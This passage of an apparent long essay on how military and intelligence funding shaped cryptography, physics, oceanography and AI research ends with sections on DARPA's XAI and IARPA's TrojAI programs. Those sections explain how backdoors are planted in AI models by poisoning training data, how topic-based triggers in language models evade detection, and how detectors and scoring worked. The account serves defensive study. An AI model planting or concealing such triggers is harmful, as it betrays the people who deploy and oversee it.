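The provider, who doesn't know the key, multiplies the two encrypted numbers, 512 and 712, and gets 364,544. The owner divides this by the key, 101, and gets a remainder of 35. Because 35 is odd, the answer is 1, which is correct for 1 × 1. Adding the two numbers instead gives 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12. Because 12 is even, the answer is 0, the correct last binary digit of 1 + 1. Any computation can be broken down into additions and multiplications like these.

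The small added numbers are called noise, and they grow. If the provider multiplies the result by 712 again, the noise becomes 35 × 5 = 175. That is more than 101, so the owner finds a remainder of 74 and reads a 0 where there should be a 1. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way around this, called bootstrapping. The provider runs the decryption steps on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key, and obtains a fresh encryption of the same digit with less noise. Bootstrapping made any computation on encrypted data possible, but extremely slow.

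DARPA wanted PROCEED for military and civilian uses, including an email filter between networks at different classification levels and a map service that could not learn where its users were. In *When Confidentiality and Security Collide*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, the DARPA office director John Launchbury estimated that Gentry's method ran 100 trillion times slower than ordinary computing. DARPA aimed to reduce the slowdown to a factor of a billion, and Launchbury estimated that it was about 100 million when the program ended in 2015.

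That would be a millionfold gain, but the starting and ending figures are both in doubt. DARPA's program page, *Programming Computation on Encrypted Data*, gives an initial slowdown of nearly 10 billion times, which would make the gain about a hundredfold. According to DARPA (2021), a computation that takes a laptop one millisecond would still take a conventional server weeks in encrypted form, a slowdown of more than a billion times. Launchbury may have been describing a favorable case.

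DARPA then turned to hardware. Its next program aimed to bring encrypted computing within a factor of ten of normal speed, according to DARPA's *DPRIVE*. The table shows how long a job that normally takes one second would take at each of these slowdowns.

| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Time for a one-second job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Launchbury's estimate for Gentry's method | 3 million years |
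| 10 billion | Starting point on the PROCEED page | 300 years |
| 1 billion | PROCEED's target | 32 years |
| 100 million | PROCEED's reported result | 3 years |
| 10 | DPRIVE's target | 10 seconds |

DARPA's *Building Hardware to Enable Continuous Data Protections* (2020) explains that ordinary processors handle 64 binary digits at a time, while DPRIVE called for chips that handle 1,024 or more. Longer numbers leave more room for noise, so the chip has to bootstrap less often. In the toy version, a key of 1,009 instead of 101 would have given the correct answer after the second multiplication, since 175 is odd and below 1,009.

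DARPA gave contracts to four teams, according to Defense One's *DARPA Seeks Chips that Can Crunch Data Without Decrypting It* (2021). Intel led one of them, working with Microsoft, and has since demonstrated a chip called Heracles. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip performs the mathematical operations needed for this kind of computing 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. Even a 5,547-fold gain would only reduce a billionfold slowdown to about 180,000-fold, though better software has probably narrowed the gap as well.

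### Hiding how a program works

In September 2014 DARPA announced SafeWare, a program to protect software that an enemy might capture and take apart. Programmers already tried to obscure their code, mainly by adding junk to it, but DARPA estimated that an attacker with basic tools could undo the best methods in about a day. The agency wanted protection that depended on hard mathematical problems, as encryption does.

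An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that anyone could run it but nobody could learn anything from it except its answers. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which concerns two programs of equal length that always give the same answers, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1. If one of the two is obfuscated, nobody should be able to tell which one it was.

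Indistinguishability obfuscation hides a secret key in a program if a second program of the same length always gives the same answers without containing the key. Anyone who found the key in the obfuscated program would know that it came from the first program and not the second, which this kind of obfuscation prevents.

In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Gentry and four others proposed the first candidate method for obfuscating all programs. Barak wrote in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* that cryptographers were "justifiably excited" because the idea put several old goals within reach, but that the constructions were extremely far from practical efficiency. *Benchmarking Obfuscators of Functionality*, an early response to the DARPA announcement, explains that evaluators would score each SafeWare obfuscator on how much it slowed a program, how much work an attacker would need to break it, and what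 it leaked through side channels such as timing.

When DARPA's four-year SafeWare program began, MeriTalk's *DARPA Researchers Begin Hunt for Unhackable Code* reported that officials expected practical products to be 10 to 20 years away. *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*, by Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, gave working results for one very simple kind of program, which accepts a single secret input and rejects all others, as a password check does. One co-author, Kurt Rohloff, led a SafeWare team. DARPA lists SafeWare as complete but gives no figures for how much it reduced the slowdown from obfuscation. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build a general obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, which settled a major theoretical question but did not make obfuscation fast enough to use.

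### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing why. The identification scheme that the Army tried to suppress in 1987 was an early example. DARPA's SIEVE program (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation) tried to make such proofs work for much more complicated claims, such as "this program has a flaw that lets an attacker take control."

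Researchers turn the claim that a program has a flaw into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that imitates a computer running the program. The circuit outputs 1 only if its hidden input makes the program misbehave. The person who found the flaw proves, gate by gate, that they know an input that produces a 1. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used the method to prove, without revealing how, that it could open a smart lock.

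The first contracts in DARPA's SIEVE program included $12.6 million for Galois and $8.5 million for Stealth Software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that proving a flaw in an image-conversion program took 17 minutes in October 2020 and 93 seconds in March 2024. In his 2023 talk *I Was Told There Would be Blockchain*, SIEVE's manager, Josh Baron, said the time per AND gate had fallen from 450 billionths of a second at the start to 4.5. Large programs were still slow to prove, because one step of a simple processor took about 21,600 AND gates. The best system could prove only some 15,000 steps a second, while an ordinary processor performs billions.

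SIEVE is the clearest case of DARPA redirecting research that was already popular. Baron explained in 2021 that researchers had mostly tried to make proofs short and quick to check because cryptocurrencies needed that. DARPA wanted proofs of very large claims, so it funded faster ways to produce them. Its stated purpose was to communicate publicly about defense capabilities without revealing secrets.

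Civilians can use the results too. Estonia offered a subsidy to buyers of electric cars who drove at least 80,000 kilometers in four years, at least 80 percent of them inside the country. Galois and the Estonian company Cybernetica built a system that lets drivers prove they qualify without handing over their travel records.

A convincing proof also needs correct software. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, without publishing the circuit. Trail of Bits' *PoC for breaking Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* contains a forged proof that exploits flaws in the unpatched code.

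### Interesting problems and political cover

Rogaway thought that homomorphic encryption and obfuscation attracted talent and money that could have gone to more useful work. He doubted that either would ever matter in practice. He also argued that funding them gave defense and intelligence agencies "risk-free political cover", since officials could speak of privacy while collecting as much data as before.

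Rogaway's example was a 2014 interview with Dan Kaufman of DARPA. Kaufman imagined that the government could collect everybody's data in encrypted form, search it without reading it, and combine a court's key with an agency's key to unlock the few matching records. Rogaway called this nonsense. Homomorphic encryption protects data because the owner holds the key, but in Kaufman's scheme the government would hold both the data and the keys. That objection is sound, but it shows only that an official could misuse the idea in an interview, not that DARPA funded the research for that purpose.

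Cryptographers also had their own reasons to work on these problems. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked in 1978 whether computers could work on encrypted data, about thirty years before Gentry answered the question. DARPA started PROCEED after Gentry's result and SafeWare about a year after the 2013 obfuscation paper, so in both cases its managers chose a topic that cryptographers already found exciting. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) found a similar exchange in the Pentagon's calls for AI research proposals and named it "mutual enlistment", because each side shapes the other's agenda. DARPA's money probably affected how many cryptographers worked on these problems, and whether they built fast software and chips as well as proving theorems, more than it affected which problems excited them.

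Rogaway's doubts about usefulness have held up better for general obfuscation than for homomorphic encryption. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google tool that converts ordinary programs into programs that run on encrypted data, and gives four AI models as examples. In principle, a hospital could send encrypted records to such a model without the company that runs it learning anything about the patients. The models are still small, and general obfuscation has no comparable use yet.

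### Two papers and their descendants

Rogaway complained more broadly about what cryptographers neglected. Encryption hides a message's contents but not who sent it to whom. In 1981, David Chaum published a way to hide the link between sender and recipient as well. Each sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relay computers. Each relay removes one layer, collects a batch of messages, and sends them on in a different order. If 100 people send messages of the same length at once, a spy watching the relays sees 100 go in and 100 come out but can't match them.

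A year later Goldwasser and Micali published the first version of their work on provably secure encryption. By October 2015 Chaum's paper had 4,481 citations and theirs had 3,818. For each paper, Rogaway looked up the ten most cited papers that cited it. Nine of the ten that cited Goldwasser and Micali appeared at leading conferences on cryptography, computer security or the theory of computing. The ten that cited Chaum had no venues in common with the first ten and appeared in places such as a mobile computing conference and a journal on wireless networks, none of which specialized in cryptography.

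In considering why cryptographers took up Goldwasser and Micali's work more readily than Chaum's, Rogaway noticed that papers citing Goldwasser and Micali presented their problems as scientific questions, whereas papers citing Chaum began with a social need. He rejected the more obvious explanation, that Goldwasser and Micali offered exact definitions and Chaum did not. Cryptographers had quickly accepted secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result without showing each other their data, even though it is harder to define than Chaum's topic and at first also lacked definitions and proofs.

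The comparison covers only ten papers on each side, and work on anonymous communication would attract network engineers anyway because it requires building relays. It is still reasonable evidence that the two lines of research separated, but poor evidence that defense grants caused the separation. By Rogaway's own count, defense sponsors supported fewer than 15 percent of American-funded CRYPTO papers until 2010, and by then cryptographers had neglected anonymous communication for decades. The first formal definition of security for Chaum's relays appeared only in 2003.

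The separation did please the NSA. An employee who attended the EUROCRYPT conference in 1992 reported seeing no new encryption systems and no new attacks on old ones, and wrote: "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

### Defense money for anonymity

Rogaway suggested that research on privacy fared badly partly because funding agencies may not want it to succeed. Tor, the best-known tool for anonymous communication, counts against that suggestion because it grew out of US Navy research. Paul Syverson, Michael Reed and David Goldschlag developed onion routing, a faster method related to Chaum's, at the US Naval Research Laboratory in the mid-1990s. Syverson then worked with Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson to turn it into Tor, which had about two million daily users by 2015.

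The Navy had a practical reason to let everybody use the anonymous network. If only government employees used it, anyone who saw a connection coming out of it would know that a government employee had made it. Rogaway acknowledged that DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the State Department had funded Tor, but said that large bureaucracies pursue conflicting aims and that some officials would like to defund or subvert it. He is probably right, which also means that "defense money" is too broad a category to predict what a particular office will support.

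DARPA went further after Rogaway's essay, when its RACE program (Resilient Anonymous Communication for Everyone) paid for a messaging system that hides its traffic inside ordinary-looking activity, such as posts on web forums or a game of Minecraft. Baron reported that the full system carried 118,557 messages a day in a demonstration with 100 clients. One contractor was also adapting methods from the program to help Tor users get around censorship.

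DARPA intended RACE mainly for people living under hostile governments, which fits its mission better than protecting Americans from the NSA would. But the same software can hide messages from any government. A narrower version of Rogaway's claim therefore still holds. Defense agencies fund work on privacy when they expect their own side to benefit, so a researcher who wants to limit American surveillance in particular has less reason to expect their support.

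The field's main conferences have also become more open to the subject. *Anamorphic Cryptography*, a list of papers on one new topic, begins with work that Giuseppe Persiano, Duong Hieu Phan and Moti Yung presented at EUROCRYPT in 2022. They considered a dictator who can demand everyone's keys. Their encrypted messages each contain a harmless message and a hidden one, and the key that the dictator obtains reveals only the harmless one.

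### Refusing the money

Rogaway advised cryptographers to think twice before accepting military funding, and he followed his own advice. His funding record lists seven NSF grants, including one for 2017 to 2022 called "Crypto-for-Privacy", and no defense grants. So civilian money for this work existed, at least for an established professor. The CRYPTO count can't show how much the NSF provided overall, because many of the papers with a defense sponsor also acknowledged NSF funding.

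Rogaway had tenure, and Baker (2015), in *Non-DoD crypto funding?*, asked how a young researcher was supposed to find money outside the Defense Department. Someone who needs several grants to pay students can't easily turn down the largest ones. A researcher's acceptance of defense money is therefore weak evidence of agreement with the agencies' aims, though this doesn't show that the agencies chose the topics badly.

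Adleman's case in 1980 was not the only time the NSA got involved in a civilian grant. Rogaway recalls that the agency tried to stop the NSF from giving him an award in 1996, but the program manager, Dana Latch, refused and told him about it.

### The NSA's own grants

The NSA began openly funding outside researchers after the dispute over Adleman's proposal. In *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), Adleman recalls choosing the NSF because he saw himself as a pure scientist. Under the settlement, researchers who took the NSA's money had to show it their papers before publication, though the agency did not expect to classify them. The agency later set up a program of modest grants for unclassified work in fields such as algebra, number theory and probability, and the American Mathematical Society organized the review of proposals.

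The National Security Agency's grants to mathematicians paid for pure research that anyone could read, in fields useful for making and breaking codes. The agency employs a great many mathematicians, so it probably gained more from the supply of graduates than from any particular theorem.

After the Snowden leaks of 2013, some mathematicians objected to any cooperation with intelligence agencies. Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago urged the American Mathematical Society to cut its ties with the NSA and compared working for the agency to working for the KGB. In Britain, Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh asked whether mathematicians should refuse to work with GCHQ. Richard George, a retired NSA mathematician, defended the agency in the society's *Notices*, arguing that nobody had proved it had weakened an encryption algorithm. The debate was mainly about whether to help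 an agency that spied on whole populations, and much less about whether its grants had changed what mathematicians studied.

The NSA was still funding university research in fiscal year 2022. *DeTorrent* (2023) acknowledges an NSA grant with that year in its number, along with support from the NSF. The project adds dummy traffic to Tor connections so that an eavesdropper can't use the timing and volume of the data to work out which websites a person is visiting.

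## How much did the sponsors change? Evidence from comparisons

Rogaway's count of acknowledgments and the NSA's grant numbers show who paid for research. Measuring how much the money changed the research requires comparing it with another field, another country, or the same field before the money arrived. Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether such comparisons are possible, mostly in the cases of physics and oceanography, which for a time depended on the military even more than cryptography did.

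### Physics with one patron

In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), the historian Paul Forman argued that military money expanded American physics and turned physicists toward techniques and gadgets and away from understanding nature for its own sake, while they still believed that they chose their own problems. According to Forman's most quoted figures, which Kaiser gives in *Physics in the 20th Century* (2020), a set of MIT lecture slides, the military supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

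The maser, a microwave amplifier that preceded the laser, shows why people disagree about what those figures mean. Charles Townes thought of it in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a committee that advised the Navy on generating shorter radio waves. The Navy wanted better radar and communications, and Townes wanted a tool for studying molecules. Both got what they wanted, and Townes later shared a Nobel Prize.

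In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles replied to Forman that there was no undistorted physics to compare the military version with, because its patrons and its times had always shaped physics. Kevles also pointed out that physics flourished and diversified under defense agencies, which paid for high-energy particle physics as well as electronics with obvious military uses.

Kevles is right that "distortion" implies a natural course for physics, and nobody can say what that would have been. But historians can still ask whether other patrons would have paid for a different mix of subjects. They can't answer that question from American universities, because only 2 percent of the money there came from other patrons.

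### What the Navy needed to know about the ocean

Naomi Oreskes took up the narrower question in *Science on a Mission* (2021), which follows American oceanography from the 1930s to the 1990s. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the Office of Naval Research was the field's only patron for several decades.

Some of the Navy's influence clearly helped oceanography. Sound travels more slowly in cold water, so a sonar pulse bends downward in the thermocline, the layer where temperature drops quickly with depth, and can miss a submarine. The Navy therefore paid oceanographers to study the thermocline, which almost everybody else had ignored. That work led to an important model of how deep water circulates.

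Secrecy did more harm. *Science on a Mission*, a 2023 review by Watkins and Ohnesorge of the book with the same title, describes how classification slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics because scientists could not discuss the evidence with colleagues who lacked clearances. Oceanographers who mapped the sea floor got around the rules by publishing blurred versions of their maps.

In 1965 Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for giant squid with Alvin, a research submarine that the Navy had paid for, but studying sea life wasn't a Navy priority either, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. This neglect became a problem after the Cold War, when oceanographers wanted to measure the ocean's temperature by sending loud pulses of sound through it. Biologists and the public asked what the noise would do to whales, and the oceanographers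 had no good answer. Oreskes calls such gaps "domains of ignorance".

Melbourne Briscoe, a former oceanographer at Woods Hole who later funded research at the Office of Naval Research, attacked the book in a 2021 review in the journal Oceanography. His main objection is that no agency can fund everything, so choosing areas that might be useful isn't the same as directing the research. By his account, the office looked for the best people and let them do what they wanted, and only a few dissenters felt constrained.

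Briscoe had a stake in the question but also firsthand knowledge, and the two accounts conflict less than the tone of the review suggests. A physical oceanographer could have complete freedom while the squid went unstudied, because the Navy had already decided to support physical oceanography much more generously than biology. Interviews with contented grant holders will tend to miss that kind of influence, since the people it affected most did not get grants.

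### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress tried to separate military research from other research. Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment, section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Defense Department from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to check how the department had applied it.

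GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the armed services had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. The Navy disqualified 219 of its 2,493 projects and the Air Force 151 of its 1,896, which leaves 64 for the Army. Only 220 of the 434 were using that year's money, accounting for $8.8 million of $379 million, about 2 percent. The long-run effect was larger, because many projects would have continued for years.

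Some of the choices were easy to defend. The Navy had spent 14 years and $256,000 on preventing tooth decay, and it concluded that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, and the Navy dropped its elementary particle program, so some of the pure physics that Kevles had described lost its military funding once the services had to justify it. The services also dropped algebraic topology and the theory of Riemann surfaces. The NSA later gave grants for equally abstract mathematics, so relevance depended on which agency was judging it.

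Whether a project was rejected also depended on which official judged it. The Pentagon gave reviewers no common criteria. In the Navy, the officers who ran the general physics program rejected 5 of 200 projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47. In the Air Force, a panel of scientists from other fields rejected 88 astronomy projects. A more senior official restored 73 of them because the panel had missed possible uses in communications and surveillance.

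Researchers did not always notice how sponsors described their work. Briscoe recalls that in the early 1970s the Office of Naval Research funded proposals from Woods Hole and then wrote its own statements of their military relevance, which described things that were not in the proposals. So an official statement of purpose from these years is poor evidence of what a scientist was trying to do.

Congress soon loosened the rule. *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that a project have a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the secretary of defense. This looser test already applied in 1970 to money authorized by "this or any other Act", although popular histories of AI often mention a stricter Mansfield Amendment in 1973.

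### Who in the Pentagon needs AI?

ARPA disqualified no projects in 1970. Its director told Congress that he had already reviewed all of them in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed them toward defense. GAO was skeptical and singled out a project of nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, which it thought belonged with the National Science Foundation. From January 1970, ARPA's staff had to explain in writing the military relevance of each new or extended project.

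The bigger change for computer scientists came five years later. On August 27, Russell (1975), an official in ARPA's computing office, told John McCarthy, head of Stanford's AI laboratory, that a decision on the laboratory's proposal would have to wait for a budget review with the director. ARPA had written more bluntly two days earlier that headquarters was not willing "to spend so much on Formal Reasoning", because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". The proposal also asked for much more money than the office had.

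In those same years the NSA was paying SRI to design an operating system that SRI could prove secure. Both projects used logic and computers to prove things, but only one had a military customer. This is about as close as the records come to showing that defense officials chose between two kinds of formal methods.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had started ARPA's computing program in the 1960s and returned to run it in 1974, had expected this. His April 1975 message to researchers is in the same Stanford file as Russell's. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI in over ten years, and its new director, George Heilmeier, wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed the work and would pay for it. Heilmeier's list of useful projects included reading Morse code through noise, picking out key words in speech and helping with sonar. The AI budget would not fall for the time being, but the same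 money now had to cover applications.

ARPA also ended its speech understanding program, although researchers had met its milestones, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. *Creating the Needed Interface* also connects the turn toward applications to the Mansfield Amendment. The dates make a direct connection doubtful, since ARPA's managers had begun to redirect research before the law, and Heilmeier arrived in January 1975, more than four years after Congress relaxed it. The amendment probably had more influence through habit, because officials who had to write down the military purpose of every project got used to asking for one.

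### Work that other people paid for

One way to test a sponsor's influence is to look at a country or industry the sponsor did not reach. In formal methods, this comparison shows that sponsors strongly influenced what people proved. People who verified systems for American military customers mostly proved that secrets could not leak, while chip makers wanted proofs that arithmetic was correct and railways wanted proofs that trains would not collide.

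By this test, the sponsors had much less influence on whether the methods would exist. Robin Milner built a proof-checking program called LCF at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory, partly with ARPA money, then moved to Edinburgh and developed it further with British civilian funding. British researchers did not need an American sponsor to continue the work. Avra Cohn used one of LCF's descendants on VIPER, and the seL4 team used another.

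Other countries provide no clean comparison for cryptography, because researchers there also studied DES, the American standard. Biham and Shamir in Israel and Matsui in Japan attacked it because so many people used it. They did not need NSA grants, but the NSA had still influenced their choice of target by advising IBM on the cipher.

Comparing sectors within the United States is also difficult, because few university departments could serve as an unfunded control group. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that federal agencies had supplied roughly 70 percent of the money for university research in computer science since 1973. Companies are a better comparison. IBM and AT&T started small AI programs in the 1950s, then cut them back and turned to practical subjects when marketable results looked more than a decade away. Federal agencies, mainly DARPA, kept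 paying. The council treats this as evidence that public money supports long-term research. That holds over the whole period, although the questions Heilmeier asked in 1975 were much like a company's.

### Before and after the money changed

A sudden change in funding makes it possible to compare the same researchers before and after. The Air Force's 1976 funding cutoff ended its work on a secure Multics, but the Bell–LaPadula model remained in use. By this test, the sponsor strongly influenced what engineers could afford to build and had less influence on an idea already in print.

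In cryptography, the obvious event to study is DARPA's arrival with large programs around 2011. Counting papers before and after would mislead, because researchers were already excited about homomorphic encryption. Suppose papers on a funded topic rise from 10 a year to 40, while papers on an equally promising topic without DARPA money rise from 10 to 25. The best estimate of the money's effect is then 15 papers a year, not 30. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and finding an equally promising topic would be hard.

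*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, uses changes in defense budgets to study the related question of whether government research money replaces what companies would have spent anyway. A simple correlation could mislead, because governments may favor industries that are already growing. The paper therefore uses the part of the change in each industry's funding that can be predicted from national defense budgets, which rise and fall largely for foreign policy reasons. If aerospace usually gets half of a country's defense research money and chemicals get a twentieth, an extra $100 million for defense research predicts $50 million more for aerospace and $5 million more for chemicals, regardless of either industry's prospects.

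Using data on industries in the richer countries and on French companies, economists found that a 10 percent increase in government-financed research raised private research spending by 4.3 percent. If an industry had $100 million of government research money and $200 million of its own, a $10 million increase in government money would lead it to add about $8.6 million. This counts against the fear that defense money simply takes scientists away from civilian work. But the economists measured how much was spent on research, not which subjects were studied, and a company may spend more of its own money to win the next defense contract.

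### Finding the same thing twice

When outsiders rediscover a secret result, the time between the two discoveries is a minimum estimate of the delay that secrecy caused. By this test, sponsors strongly influenced cryptography, since both differential cryptanalysis and public-key methods reached the public years late. The test is less informative for formal methods, which have no comparable record of secret discoveries. The closest case is model checking, which researchers in two countries invented separately, so the idea probably did not depend on any one sponsor.

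Rediscovery dates don't show how much work other people would have built on a result if they had seen it. Two patent studies try to measure that loss. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War, concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders when the war ended. Gross found that secrecy kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made it harder for companies to sell products.

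*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, by Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri, examines secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law that silenced George Davida in 1978. It matches secret applications with similar ones that the Patent Office handled normally, then counts the later patents that cited each invention or resembled it in wording. Far fewer patents cited or resembled the secret inventions, and the gap remained after the government lifted the orders.

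Neither comparison is perfect. Officials presumably hid the more important inventions, which would normally attract more follow-up work, so matching them with ordinary patents may understate the loss. Some follow-up work may also have gone on in secret, uncounted, which would overstate the loss. The results also aren't specific to ciphers. Still, they suggest that the public lost more from secrecy about differential cryptanalysis than the 16-year delay indicates, because other designers could have spent those years building on the idea.

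### Acknowledgments and decisions

Funding acknowledgments are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. They show a real change in cryptography, where Rogaway found that a much larger share of papers acknowledged defense funding after 2010. They also show that both military and civilian agencies funded early model checking. They don't show what researchers in either field would have done with other funding.

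Asking the people involved doesn't solve this problem. Officials at the Office of Naval Research invented military reasons for work when the researchers had none in mind. Oreskes found that oceanographers did the opposite, later leaving the military purpose out of their own histories. Many accounts of Alvin begin with scientific curiosity and skip its first three years, when the Navy used it for its own missions. Briscoe thinks the writers were only listing the scientific dives, which may be true of some writers.

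Records of a decision are better evidence of sponsors' influence than a list of sponsors, because they include the reason for it. Honeywell's marketing estimate shows why the company stopped doing formal proofs. ARPA's managers told Stanford which part of its proposal they did not want to pay for, and why. The NSA holds most of the records of this kind for cryptography, and it took decades to release even its request for a shorter DES key.

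## What defense agencies have asked of research on AI interpretability and alignment

Historians of oceanography and cryptography had to search archives to learn what military sponsors wanted. American defense and intelligence agencies have published much of what they wanted from AI research, sometimes including how they scored the results. Three programs that began between 2017 and 2020 aimed to explain AI systems to their users, find hidden triggers in them and protect them from deceptive inputs. In June 2026 DARPA began recruiting universities for a broader program, AI Forge.

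### Explanations that help a person decide

DARPA started its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2017. Neural networks had become the best tools for tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs, but an analyst who saw a network label a truck as a missile launcher had no way to find out why. David Gunning, the program's manager, funded 11 teams to build systems that explained their outputs and another team to study the psychology of explanation.

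One common explanation was a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. If the map highlights the launcher's tubes, the analyst has some reason to accept the label. If it highlights the mud around the wheels, the network has probably learned a shortcut from its training photographs.

The program judged explanations by their effect on users. In studies with thousands of participants, the teams tested whether people liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, trusted it to the right degree and did their task better. Gunning and colleagues reported in 2021 that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough to need them. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them could hurt performance.

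This is a sensible test for a sponsor whose staff must decide whether to act on a machine's advice. But people can like and use an explanation that has little to do with how the network works. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of some networks (the numbers that determine what a network does) with random numbers, and several popular kinds of heat map hardly changed.

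### A model with a hidden trigger

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, announced its TrojAI program in February 2019 and began the research in 2020. A Trojan, or backdoor, in an AI model is a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a network that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

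Attackers usually plant a Trojan by adding examples with the trigger and the wrong answer to the training data, and they may not need many. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), mentions successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005 percent of the data, or 50 examples in a million. Academics had published the first attacks by 2017, so IARPA took up a problem that others had found, as DARPA did with homomorphic encryption.

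IARPA assumed that an agency receives a finished model from a vendor or the internet and can't see how it was trained, so a detector has to work on the model itself. The program therefore did little work on finding poisoned data before training. It also set aside Trojans built into a network's layout, because an agency can compare the layout with well-known designs.

The US standards institute, NIST, and other testers trained collections of clean and poisoned models, published some for practice and kept the rest secret. Research teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, and NIST ran it on the secret models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The testers kept another set of models to check whether teams had just tuned their detectors to the leaderboard. In later rounds they published far fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, because a real buyer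 would rarely have many.

One of the two methods the teams settled on was weight analysis, in which a detector computes statistics from the model's weights, such as the largest value in each layer, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. This is fast, but in a large model the traces of a Trojan are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Trigger inversion is slower but worked better as models grew. For each label a network can give, the detector searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any picture. If a patch of a few pixels makes the network label every picture "civilian", while every other label needs a patch covering half the picture, the small patch is probably a trigger or something that works like one.

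Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because a program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but has to swap one word for another. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments has 32,000^5, or about 3.4 × 10^22, possible triggers of five pieces, which is more than 400,000 times the number of DES keys. A detector doesn't have to try them all, but the trigger may not be a fixed phrase. Some researchers planted Trojans that respond to a subject, such as computer science, however the user words the question. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

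### What the TrojAI scores rewarded

At first the leaderboard ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of being poisoned, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 for p = 0.9, 6.9 for p = 0.999 and infinite for p = 1. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned never to give extreme ones. This improved their scores but didn't help them find more Trojans.

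The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. ROC-AUC measures the right skill, but a buyer with one model also needs to know how high a score should cause alarm, and that depends on how common Trojans are.

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 is poisoned, it will flag about 50 clean models for every poisoned one it catches, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct.

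False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because models nobody has tampered with can have triggers too. A network whose training images show cows only on grass may label anything on grass as a cow, and an enemy could exploit this as easily as a planted trigger. The program called these natural Trojans. They make detection results harder to interpret, since a detected trigger may be a real weakness that nobody planted.

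The testers also checked whether detectors could find Trojans that worked only some of the time, which could still serve an attacker with many chances to use them. In a round on question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well on these weaker Trojans. In a round on language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the official test, which included only Trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable Trojans, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. The set was small, but the result is a reason for caution about perfect scores.

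From 2022 the program also covered the removal of Trojans. It scored this with a measure called fidelity:

```
fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success)
           × (ability after ÷ ability before)
```

For language models, "ability" is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 40 percent and the exam score from 60 to 52 percent, fidelity is 0.6 × 52/60, or 0.52. The best language-model entry on the leaderboard also scored 0.52. Two other entries left models with exam scores of about 25 and 23 percent, about what random guessing would score with four choices.

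The formula gives such repairs too high a score. A method that removed the Trojan completely but reduced the model's accuracy from 60 percent to chance would still score 0.42. No team found a way to be sure that a Trojan was gone.

### Where TrojAI touched interpretability

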